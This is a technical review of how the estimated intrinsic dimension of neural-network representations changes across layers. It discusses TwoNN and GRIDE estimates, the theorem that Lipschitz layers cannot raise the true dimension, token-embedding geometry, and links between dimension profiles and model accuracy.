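The experiments used two convolutional classifiers. One, called DeepNet, learned Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of ten kinds of clothing and accessories, and reached 91% accuracy on new images. The other, a ResNet, learned CIFAR-10 and reached 88%. In both networks, the number of units grows only at the first layer, from 784 to 25,088 in DeepNet and from 3,072 to 16,384 in the ResNet.

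Recanatesi and colleagues estimated the dimension of each of the ten categories separately and averaged the results. They used TwoNN as a local measure, together with a global one. The global measure links each image to its 20 nearest neighbours and finds the shortest path between every two images along these links. Its estimate is the dimension of the hypersphere on which distances between random points are distributed most like the lengths of these paths. Both measures rose across the first layers of both trained networks and fell across the last layers.

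Applying ReLU multiplied the estimate by 1.16 ± 0.19 on average across all the networks and categories. Five such steps would roughly double the estimate if nothing else changed it. But the uncertainty is larger than the increase, so a single ReLU step may well leave the estimate unchanged or lower it. Early convolutional layers also tended to raise the dimension, while most of the decrease came from multiplying by the weight matrix before ReLU.

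ReLU can bend a straight line. The points (−1, 2), (0.5, 0.5) and (2, −1) lie on one line, but setting their negative coordinates to zero gives (0, 2), (0.5, 0.5) and (2, 0), which do not. *Logit-Based Losses Limit the Effectiveness of Feature Knowledge Distillation* (2025) uses a similar picture to show how ReLU makes data span more linear dimensions. The bent line still has an ID of 1, and TwoNN returns about 1 if the sample is dense enough to follow the bends. The estimate rises only when the bends are so close together that a point's nearest neighbours often lie on another stretch of the line, as in a crumpled piece of string.

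A new feature doesn't have to add new information. If a layer computes $x^2$ from $x$, the pairs $(x, x^2)$ form a curve that spans two linear dimensions but has an ID of 1. The curve is useful because one straight cut can separate the middle values of $x$ from the extreme ones, which is impossible on the original line. Feature generation therefore explains a rise in linear dimension more directly than a rise in nearest-neighbour estimates.

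A layer can raise nearest-neighbour estimates by amplifying small differences. In the rectangle example, a layer could stretch the width by 100,000 instead of shrinking the length by that factor. The result would again be a square, and TwoNN would return the same estimate because it uses only ratios of distances. An ID curve alone therefore can't show whether the early layers suppress dominant features or amplify faint ones. The information measurements on VGG-16 suggest that both happen, since brightness fades while contrast and edges become easier to read from single units.

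### What untrained networks add

Untrained networks give another reason to doubt that removing irrelevant features explains the whole rise. In both networks that Recanatesi and colleagues studied, convolutional layers tended to raise the local dimension even with random weights, while fully connected layers tended to lower it. An untrained network can't have learned which features are irrelevant, so part of the rise in these networks must come from the layers' operations.

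Training raised the local dimension slightly in the first layers and lowered it considerably in the last ones. In DeepNet, the global dimension changed in the same way. In the ResNet, training raised the global dimension at every layer. The ResNet's local and global dimensions were very different before training and nearly equal afterwards. Recanatesi and colleagues suggest that an untrained ResNet already extracts features that distinguish nearby images, and that training spreads these distinctions over the whole point cloud.

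Untrained VGG-16 had flat TwoNN curves instead, so the architecture's contribution may vary from case to case. Training had a more consistent effect, raising the local estimate in early layers and lowering it near the output in both studies.

### Gradient noise as a cause of the fall

A network can classify correctly without compressing its representations, because its last layer can ignore directions it doesn't need. Recanatesi and colleagues argue that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, removes these directions anyway. This method computes each change to the weights from a small random batch of examples, so the weights keep jittering around the values that training on the full set would give.

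Their argument uses a network with one hidden layer and represents the jitter as random noise on the output weights. Let $h$ be the hidden representation of an image, $w$ the weights that one output unit applies to it, and $y$ the correct output. Add noise $\sigma\xi$ to the weights, where each element of $\xi$ is independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The average squared error is then

$$\left\langle \big(y - (w + \sigma\xi)\cdot h\big)^2 \right\rangle = (y - w\cdot h)^2 + \sigma^2 |h|^2$$

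The noise therefore acts as a penalty on the squared length of $h$. Suppose $w = (1, 0)$, the correct output is 3, and the hidden representation is $(3, 4)$. The output is correct, and the penalty is $25\sigma^2$. Changing the representation to $(3, 0)$ leaves the output unchanged and reduces the penalty to $9\sigma^2$. Training thus tends to shrink the representation along every direction that the output weights don't use.

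With 10 output units, the weights can use at most 10 directions of the last hidden layer. If that layer has 200 units, at least 190 directions only add to the penalty. An earlier layer feeds a layer with many more units, which can use more directions. This would explain why compression is strongest near the output, although the analysis covers only one hidden layer.

The compression is complete only in a linear network. With ReLU, a representation can't contain negative numbers, and the network may have to keep some unused variation to avoid them. The network also keeps extra dimensions when they help separate the categories, because removing them would raise the error by more than it lowers the penalty.

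Recanatesi and colleagues tested the prediction in a seven-layer, fully connected network with 200 units per layer, trained on Fashion-MNIST. When they added extra noise to the weights during training, the dimension fell more steeply across the layers. Smaller batches, which make the updates noisier, had a similar effect. This is good evidence that noise can cause compression, because they changed the noise directly. It is less clear how much of the fall in ordinary training comes from noise, since real gradient noise is correlated between weights but the analysis treats it as independent.

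Noise can't be the only influence on the last layers. Training on random labels also involves noisy updates, yet it made the estimated ID rise toward the output. This is compatible with the argument, because the need for extra directions to fit arbitrary labels can outweigh the penalty.

### Do 1,000 classes need ten dimensions?

Ansuini and colleagues offer a separate argument for where the fall should stop. They write that a network can recognise $N_c$ classes only if

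$$N_c \le 2^{\mathrm{ID}}$$

which gives the minimum of about 10 for 1,000 classes, but assumes that each coordinate takes only two values.

With real-valued coordinates, an ordinary output layer can read all 1,000 classes from a single line. Place the images of class 1 near $x = 1$, those of class 2 near $x = 2$, and so on, with gaps between them. Let the score for class $k$ be

$$s_k = 2kx - k^2$$

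This equals $x^2 - (x-k)^2$, so the class whose number is closest to $x$ always gets the highest score, and every image gets the right label. At $x = 7$, for example, class 7 gets 49, while classes 6 and 8 get 48. Every score is a linear function of $x$, so the vectors of 1,000 scores also lie on a straight line, and the output has an ID of 1.

The general requirement is $q^{\mathrm{ID}} \ge N_c$, where $q$ is the number of values the network can distinguish along each coordinate. For 1,000 classes, the minimum is 10 dimensions if $q = 2$, 3 if $q = 10$, and 1 if $q = 1{,}000$.

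Trained networks may still not put the classes on a single line, because a small disturbance could then change the label. Near $x = 1{,}000$, for example, the correct score is 1,000,000 and the next-best is 999,999. Spreading the classes over more dimensions allows wider gaps without such large weights. An output ID of about 10 may therefore be a reasonable compromise, but the number of classes doesn't require it.

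The bound also doesn't apply to the layer-by-layer estimates, because each one covers a single category. A network could map each category to its own point, with an ID of 0, and still keep all 1,000 categories separate.

When Recanatesi and colleagues trained their ResNet on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories instead of 10, the dimension didn't increase significantly at any layer. Under the binary formula, the minimum would double from 3.3 to 6.6. They also measured each category separately, so the result doesn't refute the formula, but it gives no sign that the number of classes controls the ID.

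### A task where the dimension only falls

If irrelevant variation causes the rise, a network trained on data without such variation should show only a fall. Cagnetta and colleagues built an artificial task, the Random Hierarchy Model, in which one can follow this process. Each class label generates a short group of high-level features, each of which generates a group of lower-level ones, and so on down to the input. For example, a label might generate a face and a body, and the face might generate eyes and a mouth.

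Each step offers a choice among several equivalent groups, which Cagnetta and colleagues call synonyms. With three levels, groups of two features and eight synonyms for every feature, one label leads to 2, then 4, then 8 features, which requires seven choices among synonyms. Eight classes then give $8 \times 8^7$, or about 17 million, possible inputs. None of the seven choices affects the label, so a network can solve the task by discarding them level by level.

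Convolutional networks trained on this task do so. Cagnetta and colleagues tested this by replacing groups in an input with synonyms and comparing how far its representation moved with the distance between the representations of two random inputs. Given enough training examples, representations from the second layer on hardly changed after swaps at the lowest level, those from the third layer on hardly changed after swaps at the next level, and so on. This took about $n_c m^L$ examples for $n_c$ classes, $m$ synonyms and $L$ levels, or 4,096 in the example above. The network also began to classify new inputs correctly at about this number.

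Ignoring the lowest level removes four of the seven choices, ignoring the next removes two, and ignoring the last removes one. The representations should therefore vary in fewer and fewer ways. To estimate their dimension, Cagnetta and colleagues measured how quickly the average distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks as points are added. This distance shrinks more slowly in higher dimensions. The estimate fell at every layer, with no early rise.

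*How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (2024) uses a later version of the task in which the positions of the informative features can shift. Deeper layers learned to ignore both these shifts and the synonyms.

Cagnetta and colleagues attribute the steady fall to their data having no "spurious or noisy directions". They infer that such directions can produce an artificial rise in other networks, as in the stretched manifold. They add that the dimension of a smooth manifold cannot really increase. The original MNIST network also showed no rise, which is consistent with this view.

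The result also limits the feature-generation account by showing that computing useful features is not enough to raise the estimate. The network has to compute new high-level features at each layer to solve the task, yet the dimension falls from the start.

This is only indirect evidence about photographs. The dimension curve comes from a network trained on one instance of the task, and the inputs are sequences of discrete symbols, which cannot vary smoothly as lighting and pose do. The choice of synonyms is also irrelevant to the label, but no single choice dominates the distances between inputs. Adding a variable that dominates those distances but is irrelevant to the label, as random brightness did for MNIST, would test the explanation more directly.

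### Proposed causes in language models

The explanations for language models are less tested, because they come mainly from observing trained models rather than changing a suspected cause. Schulte and Rügamer found that in the early layers of Llama, Mistral and Pythia, the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts. The ratios between these distances therefore shrink toward 1, which raises the estimated ID. In later layers, the distances to farther neighbours grow slightly faster, which lowers the estimate a little.

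Suppose a text's two nearest neighbours are at distances of 10 and 11, a ratio of 1.1. If every point had this ratio, the TwoNN estimate would be 10.5. If a block then adds to each text a vector unrelated to the text's current position, the squared distances between texts all grow by about the same amount. An increase of 300 turns the squared distances of 100 and 121 into 400 and 421. The distances become 20 and about 20.5, and the estimate rises to 39. Doubling both distances would have left the estimate at 10.5 because the ratio would not have changed.

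This describes how the estimate rises but not why the model moves the texts apart in this way. Schulte and Rügamer rule out the model's width, which is constant, and the average angle between the vectors of different prompts, which hardly changes. The vectors do get longer from layer to layer, in a pattern similar to the growth in distances.

This expansion raises the estimate only if it is uneven. Entropy rises over the early layers, which suggests that the expansion is uneven and spreads variance from a few directions to many. Schulte and Rügamer propose that the model moves the last tokens of different texts into different regions as it adds the context needed to predict the next word. Their proposal is similar to feature generation and to the common view that the peak marks the emergence of abstract features.

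The low ID of shuffled text somewhat supports this idea, but shuffling changes many things at once. An experiment more like the brightness experiment would vary a single property of the texts, such as topic or style, and measure how the rise in ID changes.

The gradient-noise argument may partly explain why the fall is less complete in language models. A classifier with ten outputs uses at most ten directions of its last hidden layer. A language model scores tens of thousands of tokens, so its output weights can use all 4,096 directions of its last hidden layer, and noise in those weights would do little to make training eliminate any of them. This fits the second rise that many language models show near the output, but it is only an extrapolation from a small classifier with one hidden layer.

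## Can a layer raise the intrinsic dimension at all?

By the strict definition, a layer of a standard network cannot raise the intrinsic dimension (ID) of its input. The true ID is a limit as distances shrink to zero, and Schulte and Rügamer proved in 2026 that this limit never increases under a Lipschitz map, a function that stretches distances by no more than a fixed factor. Almost every layer in common use is a Lipschitz map, so the early rise in an image classifier's ID profile must be a rise only in the estimate.

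Cagnetta and colleagues had already made this point about smooth manifolds, as had *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, a 2023 thesis on the same artificial task. Schulte and Rügamer's version doesn't require a smooth manifold, and they checked it against the components of networks.

### The proof

A map $f$ is Lipschitz if there is a number $L$ such that, for every two points $x$ and $y$,

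$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le L\,|x-y|$$

The pointwise dimension at $x$ is the exponent $d$ in the rule that a small ball of radius $r$ around $x$ holds a probability of about $r^d$. Let $P$ be the distribution of representations before a layer and $Q$ the distribution after it. The layer sends every point within $\rho$ of $x$ to a point within $L\rho$ of $f(x)$. The ball of radius $L\rho$ around $f(x)$ therefore holds at least as much probability as the original ball:

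$$Q\big(B(f(x), L\rho)\big) \ge P\big(B(x,\rho)\big)$$

Now take logarithms and divide by $\log(L\rho)$. This is negative when $\rho$ is small, so the inequality reverses:

$$\frac{\log Q(B(f(x),L\rho))}{\log (L\rho)} \le \frac{\log P(B(x,\rho))}{\log\rho + \log L}$$

As $\rho$ shrinks to zero, $\log\rho$ goes to minus infinity and the constant $\log L$ becomes negligible. The left side then approaches the true ID after the layer, and the right side approaches the true ID before it. The layer can spread the points out by a factor of $L$, but this changes the constant in front of $r^d$ and leaves the exponent the same.

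If the layer also never shrinks distances by more than a fixed factor, the true ID stays the same. The ID can fall when the layer merges points. For example, ReLU can map a line segment to a single point.

The same result has long been a textbook fact for the Hausdorff dimension, which is defined by covering a set with small pieces. The textbook version also covers maps that only satisfy $|f(x)-f(y)| \le L|x-y|^\alpha$ for some $\alpha$ below 1, which can raise the dimension by a factor of up to $1/\alpha$. For example, the Hilbert curve, which passes through every point of a square, has $\alpha = 1/2$ and turns a line segment into a two-dimensional set.

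### Which layers the theorem covers

Schulte and Rügamer's list of Lipschitz components includes fully connected and convolutional layers, pooling, shortcut connections, softmax, and activation functions such as ReLU and tanh. It also includes normalisation steps, which are Lipschitz because implementations add a small constant before dividing by a vector's size. Without that constant, tiny vectors pointing in opposite directions would end up far apart. A chain of Lipschitz maps is also Lipschitz, with a factor no larger than the product of the individual factors. Thirty layers that each triple distances could stretch them by a factor of about $2 \times 10^{14}$, but the theorem holds for any finite $L$.

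Self-attention is not Lipschitz if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. The weight that one token gives another depends on a product of their vectors, so a small change can shift the weights more when the vectors are longer, and no single $L$ works for every length. Schulte and Rügamer reply that self-attention is Lipschitz on any bounded set of inputs. The lack of a single $L$ matters even less for pointwise dimension, because the proof uses only tiny balls around one point and $L$ can therefore differ from point to point.

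Some operations, such as rounding or the choice of MLPs in a mixture-of-experts model, are discontinuous, so Schulte and Rügamer restrict the theorem to regions where the layer is Lipschitz. Jumps between finitely many such regions wouldn't raise the Hausdorff dimension of the whole set, because a finite union has the dimension of its highest-dimensional part.

A more important condition is that each representation depends only on the one before it. This is true of a complete layer in VGG-16, but not of a single token's vector in a transformer. For example, the true ID of a vision transformer's class token starts at zero and can rise in the first block. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the new variation comes from the other tokens.

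The true ID of the class token can rise from one block to the next, but it still can't exceed that of the images, because the map from image to token is Lipschitz. The same applies to averages over tokens, which Valeriani and colleagues used for proteins and images, and to the outputs of single attention heads or MLPs. Schulte and Rügamer's own vision-transformer curves use the class token, so the theorem doesn't rule out a real rise there. The contradiction is clearest for convolutional classifiers, where researchers measured whole layers.

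### What follows for the estimates

Ansuini and colleagues had warned that high estimates are only lower bounds. Schulte and Rügamer show that the bias is also inconsistent, meaning that a layer with a higher true ID doesn't always get a higher estimate, so even the shape of a curve can't be trusted. If the estimate rises between two layers while the true ID stays the same or falls, the bias must differ between them. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimated patterns are "not at all indicative" of the true IDs.

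The theorem implies that the bias in the ID estimates changes across layers. It also allows the true ID to fall, so part of the decline toward the output may be real. We can't tell how much from the estimates, because a bias that changes enough to produce the rise could also produce a fall.

The estimate can also become more accurate as it rises, without contradicting the theorem. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and camera noise can change each of them independently. The true ID of the input could therefore be as high as 150,528. If it is, an estimate of 100 in a middle layer is closer to the truth than a lower estimate at the input. The estimate for the stretched rectangle likewise rose from 1 to the correct value of 2.

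The argument also covers data that don't lie on a single manifold. Schulte and Rügamer cite earlier evidence that images of different classes lie on separate manifolds, each with its own dimension. Pointwise dimension is local, so the theorem applies to each manifold separately. The Hausdorff dimension of the whole collection is the largest of the individual dimensions, so it can't increase either. The rise they found within single ImageNet categories in ResNet-34 therefore conflicts with the true ID as much as the rise in the average does.

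### Language-model representations have a true ID of zero

For language models, Schulte and Rügamer reach the more radical conclusion that the set of possible representations has a Hausdorff dimension of zero. A vocabulary is finite, so there are finitely many texts of any given length (about $10^{94}$ texts of 20 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000). The set of all texts of finite length is therefore countable, meaning that the texts can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A model without randomness turns each text into one point per layer and position, so the set of possible representations is also countable, and any countable set has a Hausdorff dimension of zero.

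The pointwise dimension is also zero. Suppose a text occurs with probability $c$. Its representation is a single point, and every ball around that point holds a probability of at least $c$, however small the radius $r$. Therefore

$$0 \le \frac{\log P(B(x,r))}{\log r} \le \frac{\log c}{\log r} \to 0$$

For a text with a probability of $10^{-30}$, this upper bound is still 1 at a radius of $10^{-30}$. It falls to 0.01 only at a radius of $10^{-3000}$, which is too small for ordinary computer number formats to represent. The limit is correct, but it describes distances too small to affect how the model works.

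The true ID is zero at every layer, for trained and untrained models and for ordinary and shuffled text, so it can't explain any difference between their curves. It also makes the monotonicity theorem trivial for language models, because a dimension that stays at zero never rises.

Stored images are also finite in number, since each pixel takes one of a limited set of values. Schulte and Rügamer argue that the zero result doesn't carry over to images, because light varies continuously and the steps between pixel values are an artefact of recording. There is no such continuum between two words. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the true ID of images depend on an idealisation, and one could idealise text too. Air consists of separate molecules, so its density has no useful limit as the volume shrinks, but its density per cubic millimetre is still meaningful. The dimension of a set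 of texts may likewise be meaningful at distances much larger than the gaps between texts.

### Do token embeddings form a manifold?

Even at such distances, the points may not lie on anything like a smooth surface. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested this for the vectors that a model looks up for each token before its first block. They counted how many other tokens lie within a radius $r$ of a given token. If the tokens lie on a $d$-dimensional manifold and the radius is small enough that its curvature doesn't matter, the count grows like $r^d$, so a plot of its logarithm against $\log r$ is a straight line with slope $d$. A significant change in slope is therefore evidence that the tokens don't lie on a manifold.

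They also tested a looser structure, a fibre bundle, in which every point of a low-dimensional base has extra directions attached, just as a sheet of paper has thickness. The slope can then drop once the radius exceeds the thickness, but it should never increase. The table gives the number of tokens that failed each test at a significance level of 0.001, and the median slope before and after the change.

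| Model | Tokens | Fail the manifold test | Fail the fibre-bundle test (small, large radius) | Median dimension, small radius | Median dimension, large radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12, 7 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0, 1 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1, 2 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0, 0 | 108 | 5 |

Only about one token in a thousand fails the manifold test. One genuine failure is enough to show that the whole set isn't a manifold, but how well a manifold describes the other tokens remains unknown, because passing the test doesn't prove that they lie on one. Robinson and colleagues also had to judge from plots how large a radius they could use before curvature mattered. If they chose one that was too large, the data could still lie on a very sharply curved manifold.

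The variation in dimension across tokens and radii is a bigger problem for ID estimates. In Mistral, the middle half of the tokens have dimensions between 9 and 220 at small radius. TwoNN and GRIDE return one number for a whole point cloud, and when neighbourhoods differ this much, that number is an average rather than the dimension of a common surface. In Pythia, the median dimension drops from 108 to 5 as the radius grows, so the choice of scale can matter far more than the differences between layers that researchers usually interpret.

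These measurements cover only the token embeddings, not the layers where the hump appears. Robinson and colleagues prove that, for almost any choice of transformer weights, irregularities in the embeddings persist in the output if more than $2wd/\ell$ but no more than $w$ output tokens are collected. Here $w$ is the context length, $d$ the dimension of a manifold that contains the embeddings, and $\ell$ the width of the model. Using the small-radius medians for $d$, this takes 97 tokens in Mistral and 217 in Pythia, both far below the 4,096-token context they used. In GPT-2 it would take 1,038, slightly more than its context of 1,024. Trained weights could still be among the exceptions, so this is an indirect argument that hidden layers are irregular too.

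### Does growth in vector length raise the estimate?

In the early layers of language models, the vectors get longer and the ratios of neighbour distances approach 1. Schulte and Rügamer consider this expansion the likely cause of the ID curves. But longer vectors are not enough to raise the estimate, because doubling every vector leaves the ratios unchanged. A layer has to add variation to each text's vector that is nearly unrelated to its current position and spread over many directions.

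Convolutional networks show that growth in length isn't necessary either. In AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, Schulte and Rügamer found that the vectors tend to get shorter with depth, while the estimated ID still rises early on. They expected the shortening because later layers mostly have fewer units. They attribute the shape of the ID curve to the distances to the first five neighbours, which grow and shrink by similar amounts in these networks.

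This is partly a restatement, because a higher TwoNN estimate always means the ratios are closer to 1. Schulte and Rügamer's match between estimated ID and entropy is more informative, because entropy doesn't use neighbour distances.

### Dimension at a finite scale

How can a layer add variation that looks unrelated to a point's position if it is a fixed, Lipschitz function of that position? It can if it varies quickly. Consider the map

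$$t \mapsto (t, \sin(10^6\, t)), \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

The map is Lipschitz, with $L$ of about a million. Its input is a line and its output is a curve, so the true ID is 1 before and after. But if we draw 1,000 random values of $t$, neighbouring values are about 0.001 apart, and the sine completes about 159 cycles between them. The second coordinate looks random, the points appear to fill a rectangle, and TwoNN returns about 2. We would need around 200 billion points for neighbours along the curve to be as close together as its adjacent strands.

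The estimate can rise without a steep map. In the stretched rectangle, it doubled even though the layer only shrank one direction and so had $L = 1$. A random tanh layer with very large weights behaves like a map with $\alpha = 1/2$ at the distances that the data can resolve, and the estimate doubles just as the true ID could under such a map.

These examples support a reply to Schulte and Rügamer's theorem that was available before they published it. Cheng and colleagues wrote that the ID of almost every real-world system depends on the scale at which one measures it, so they looked for a plateau. If ID means dimension at such a scale, it can rise under a Lipschitz map, and the theorem doesn't contradict the hump.

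But Cheng and colleagues also expect the "true ID" to lie at the plateau, with noise affecting the estimate at shorter distances and curvature at longer ones. This is hard to reconcile with the theorem. If there were a clean manifold beneath the noise at every layer, and each layer mapped one onto the next, the theorem would apply to these manifolds too, and their dimension couldn't rise. The plateau can rise only if variation that was too small to affect the estimate at one layer becomes large enough to affect it at the next. The plateau then measures how many directions have large variation at that layer, not the dimension of an underlying manifold.

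The finite-scale reply therefore supports the claim that the geometry really changes, but not the claim that the network gains degrees of freedom. At the peak, the distances between texts or images depend on more directions than they did at the input, and later layers may make use of this. But if the estimate grows from 5 to 19, the layer hasn't created 14 new independent features, because everything it computes is still a function of the same input.

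Finite-scale dimension also depends on how a network stores its information. In a ReLU network, multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 leaves every output the same. But differences in the unit's activation become 100 times larger, which can change the nearest neighbours and the TwoNN estimate. The true ID wouldn't change, since this only stretches one axis by a fixed factor.

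*Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) requires a dimension measure to be invariant to such changes before it is read as a property of the model. The true ID meets this requirement but is nearly useless, while the estimate fails it and is informative only about one particular set of weights. This objection to the estimate is weaker when independently trained networks have similar curves, because the stretching that training produces is evidently not random. It is also weaker for transformers, where normalisation rules out many of these changes.

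Schulte and Rügamer propose, as a minimum test for new estimators, that estimates should not increase across the layers of a Lipschitz network. They note that passing isn't sufficient; an estimator that always returned 5 would pass. The test suits estimators meant to recover the true ID, but an estimator that correctly measured dimension at a chosen scale should fail it on the sine curve.

### How later work has responded

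Some researchers have accepted the distinction. Huang and colleagues cite the theorem and use their curves for convolutional networks to study geometry and the estimator's sensitivity, not to recover the true dimension. Others keep the older reading, such as *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), which describes ID as the number of local degrees of freedom and uses TwoNN curves to decide how much capacity each layer should get. This rule could still work in practice if the curve predicts where capacity helps. But given the theorem, it can't be justified by claiming that a layer with a higher estimate has more degrees of freedom to represent.

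The closest thing to a reply is *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026). Baroni and Macocco were also among those who worked with Cheng to describe the hump in language models. The paper cites the theorem without disputing it, and examines what GRIDE measures at different scales.

The experiment used Wikipedia passages, each cut off at a noun, and the last-token vectors from every layer of Qwen3-8B. Every dataset had 10,000 passages, but the number of different final nouns ranged from 1 to 10,000. Passages that end in the same noun mostly lie close together. With 100 nouns, there are 100 passages for each. If GRIDE compares the distances to a passage's 32nd and 64th neighbours, both neighbours can end in the same noun as the passage, so the estimate describes how one word's vector varies with context. If it uses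 the 128th and 256th, both will usually end in other nouns, so the estimate describes how different words are arranged.

In general, the change begins when the farther neighbour's rank $k$ reaches the number of passages per noun, which for $N$ passages happens at $N/k$ different nouns. Osman and colleagues found the change where predicted for all six neighbour ranks they tried, from 16 to 512, and in seven further models. The Levina-Bickel estimator gave the same result.

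The peak in the middle layers appeared both before and after this change, which is good evidence that it is a real feature of the geometry rather than a product of one neighbourhood size. It doesn't show that the true ID rises, and the true ID does not rise at any layer.

Osman and colleagues also found a second, sharper peak near the output, which they call an artefact. It appears only in datasets at the transition. In early and middle layers, nearly all of a passage's closest neighbours end in the same noun. In the last layers of the most varied datasets, this share falls to between 0.2 and 0.4. The estimator is then comparing different words, so the estimate jumps.

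The second peak that Cheng and colleagues saw in five models could have the same origin. Each of their passages ends at its twentieth word, so some last tokens are very common and others occur only once, and a single estimate may mix both regimes. If so, that would weaken the idea that the late rise comes from rebuilding the output. Repeating the measurement with passages that all end in different words would test this explanation.

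The number of different words in each group can reverse which group has the higher estimated ID. In ordinary text, passages ending in nouns had a higher estimated ID than passages ending in prepositions at nearly every layer, but there were more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When Osman and colleagues used 25 words of each kind, with 400 passages per word, the prepositions had the higher estimate.

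Estimated ID can still reflect the complexity of a sentence's structure. In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena*, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared simpler and more complex sentence structures in six models. One contrast was between clauses that follow one another and clauses nested in the middle of a sentence, as in "the rat that the cat chased escaped". The more complex structures consistently had higher estimates, though the layers where the differences appeared varied by contrast. The true ID is zero for both kinds of sentence, so these differences must come from the geometry at larger distances.

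## Does the profile say how well a network works?

Researchers have linked two features of the profile to performance. Image classifiers with a lower intrinsic dimension (ID) in the last hidden layer tend to be more accurate. Language models whose ID peaks earlier, and perhaps higher, tend to predict the next token better. Both findings are correlations across small sets of networks, and the first mostly doesn't hold in language models.

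### The last hidden layer of image classifiers

Ansuini and colleagues compared the last hidden layers of their 14 ImageNet networks. They drew about 2,000 training images from all 1,000 categories and ran TwoNN on all the representations together, instead of on each category separately as they had before. The estimated intrinsic dimension ranged from about 12 for ResNet-152 to about 25 for AlexNet.

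Networks with lower estimates of intrinsic dimension had higher top-5 accuracy, the share of new images for which the correct category is among the network's five highest-scoring categories. The correlation was −0.94 across all 14 networks and −0.99 among the five ResNets. Ansuini and colleagues therefore proposed using intrinsic dimension to gauge accuracy without test images.

The correlation of 0.94 is unlikely to be due to chance. If the 14 networks were independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.82 to 0.98. But the networks belong to only three families, and members of a family differ mainly in depth. Among the ResNets, accuracy rises with depth, so any quantity that falls steadily with depth would correlate with accuracy almost as strongly.

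The choice of images may also create part of the correlation. A sample of 2,000 images from 1,000 categories has only about two images per category. A network that separates the categories well places the two images in each category close together and other images farther away. This raises the ratio of the second-neighbour distance to the first-neighbour distance, which lowers the TwoNN estimate.

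If every image has a ratio of 1.05, TwoNN estimates a dimension of 20.5. If the ratio rises to 1.2 for a quarter of the images, the estimate falls to 12.2. TwoNN would then partly measure how well the network groups images by category, which is close to measuring accuracy. Repeating the comparison with hundreds of images per category would show how much of the correlation remains.

### Medical images and stronger regularisation

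*The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (Konz and Mazurowski, 2024) derives a theoretical link between test error and the ID of the last hidden layer. The proof splits a network into its last layer and an encoder (everything before it). The basic idea is that a network is more likely to handle a new image correctly if the encoder places it near a training image. With $N$ training images and an ID of $d$, the typical distance to the nearest one scales as $N^{-1/d}$. For 1,750 images, $N^{-1/d}$ is 0.47 when the ID is 10 and 0.69 when it is 20.

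Konz and Mazurowski then examined how the logarithm of the test error scales with TwoNN estimates for networks trained on natural and medical images. They also argue that the ID of a dataset is roughly an upper limit on the ID of the last hidden layer. This makes comparisons between datasets hard to interpret, because a more complex dataset could raise both the ID and the error even if lowering the ID of a given network wouldn't make it more accurate. In their later study of where the ID peaks, they still wrote that it was unknown whether the ImageNet result holds for other kinds of data.

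Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2022), in *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations*, varied the training instead of only comparing finished networks. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with different amounts of weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero, or dropout, which switches off random units during training. Both are forms of regularisation, which discourages overfitting. Every network classified its training images perfectly, so their accuracy differed only on new images.

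Stronger regularisation lowered the TwoNN estimate in the last hidden layer. Accuracy on new images tended to be higher when this estimate was lower and when the peak estimate, which came after the first residual block, was higher. Accuracy also rose with the ratio of the peak to the last-layer estimate.

The relation no longer held when regularisation became too strong. Accuracy and the peak ID then fell quickly, especially on CIFAR-100, while the last-layer ID kept falling. A low ID near the output is therefore not enough for high accuracy. Brown and colleagues suggest that excessive regularisation prevents the early layers from extracting varied features. But weight decay and dropout affect much more than ID, so the experiment doesn't show that the change in ID caused the change in accuracy.

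They also trained 16 small transformers on division in modular arithmetic, another task that can lead to grokking. The ID in the last layer dropped when the models suddenly began to solve new examples. Its lowest value averaged 8.5 in models that learned the task and 16.2 in those that didn't. In some runs with little training data, the ID spiked before it dropped.

Four years before Schulte and Rügamer published their theorem, Brown and colleagues had noted that the true ID can't rise across layers. They attributed the hump to errors in the estimator but considered the estimates useful for comparing networks.

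*Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) still cites the ImageNet correlation between low ID and accuracy as evidence that more concise features generalise better. It also describes earlier work that linked a rise in the last layer's ID to overfitting on noisy labels, although VGG-16 showed such a rise without much overfitting.

### The last layer of language models

Joshi and colleagues looked for the same correlation in their survey of 28 language models. In the Llama family, lower last-layer ID correlated with higher accuracy on several question sets, but the strength of the correlation varied widely between sets. The correlation disappeared when they included all models that beat the baseline accuracy. They concluded that last-layer ID is a very weak predictor of accuracy.

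Because models that can't do a task differ in many ways from models that can, including both kinds can produce a correlation that doesn't help rank the capable ones. The 14 image classifiers could all do their task, so such a mix can't explain the ImageNet result. But a classifier's last hidden layer only has to support a choice between categories, whereas a language model's last layer has to support predictions for any text, even when the test question has only four possible answers.

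### Peak height, peak onset and surprisal

For language models, Cheng and colleagues compared the ID peak with surprisal, the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the actual next token. Surprisal is lower when the model predicts better. If the model gives a token a probability of 1/8, for example, the surprisal for that token is $\ln 8$, or about 2.1.

They correlated surprisal with the maximum ID and with the relative depth at which the peak begins, across all 15 combinations of their five models and three text collections. They used Spearman's $\rho$, which compares rankings instead of values. Surprisal had a $\rho$ of −0.46 with peak height ($p = 0.09$) and 0.65 with peak onset ($p = 0.01$). Prediction therefore tended to be better when the peak was higher or started earlier, but only the result for onset is significant at the usual 5% level.

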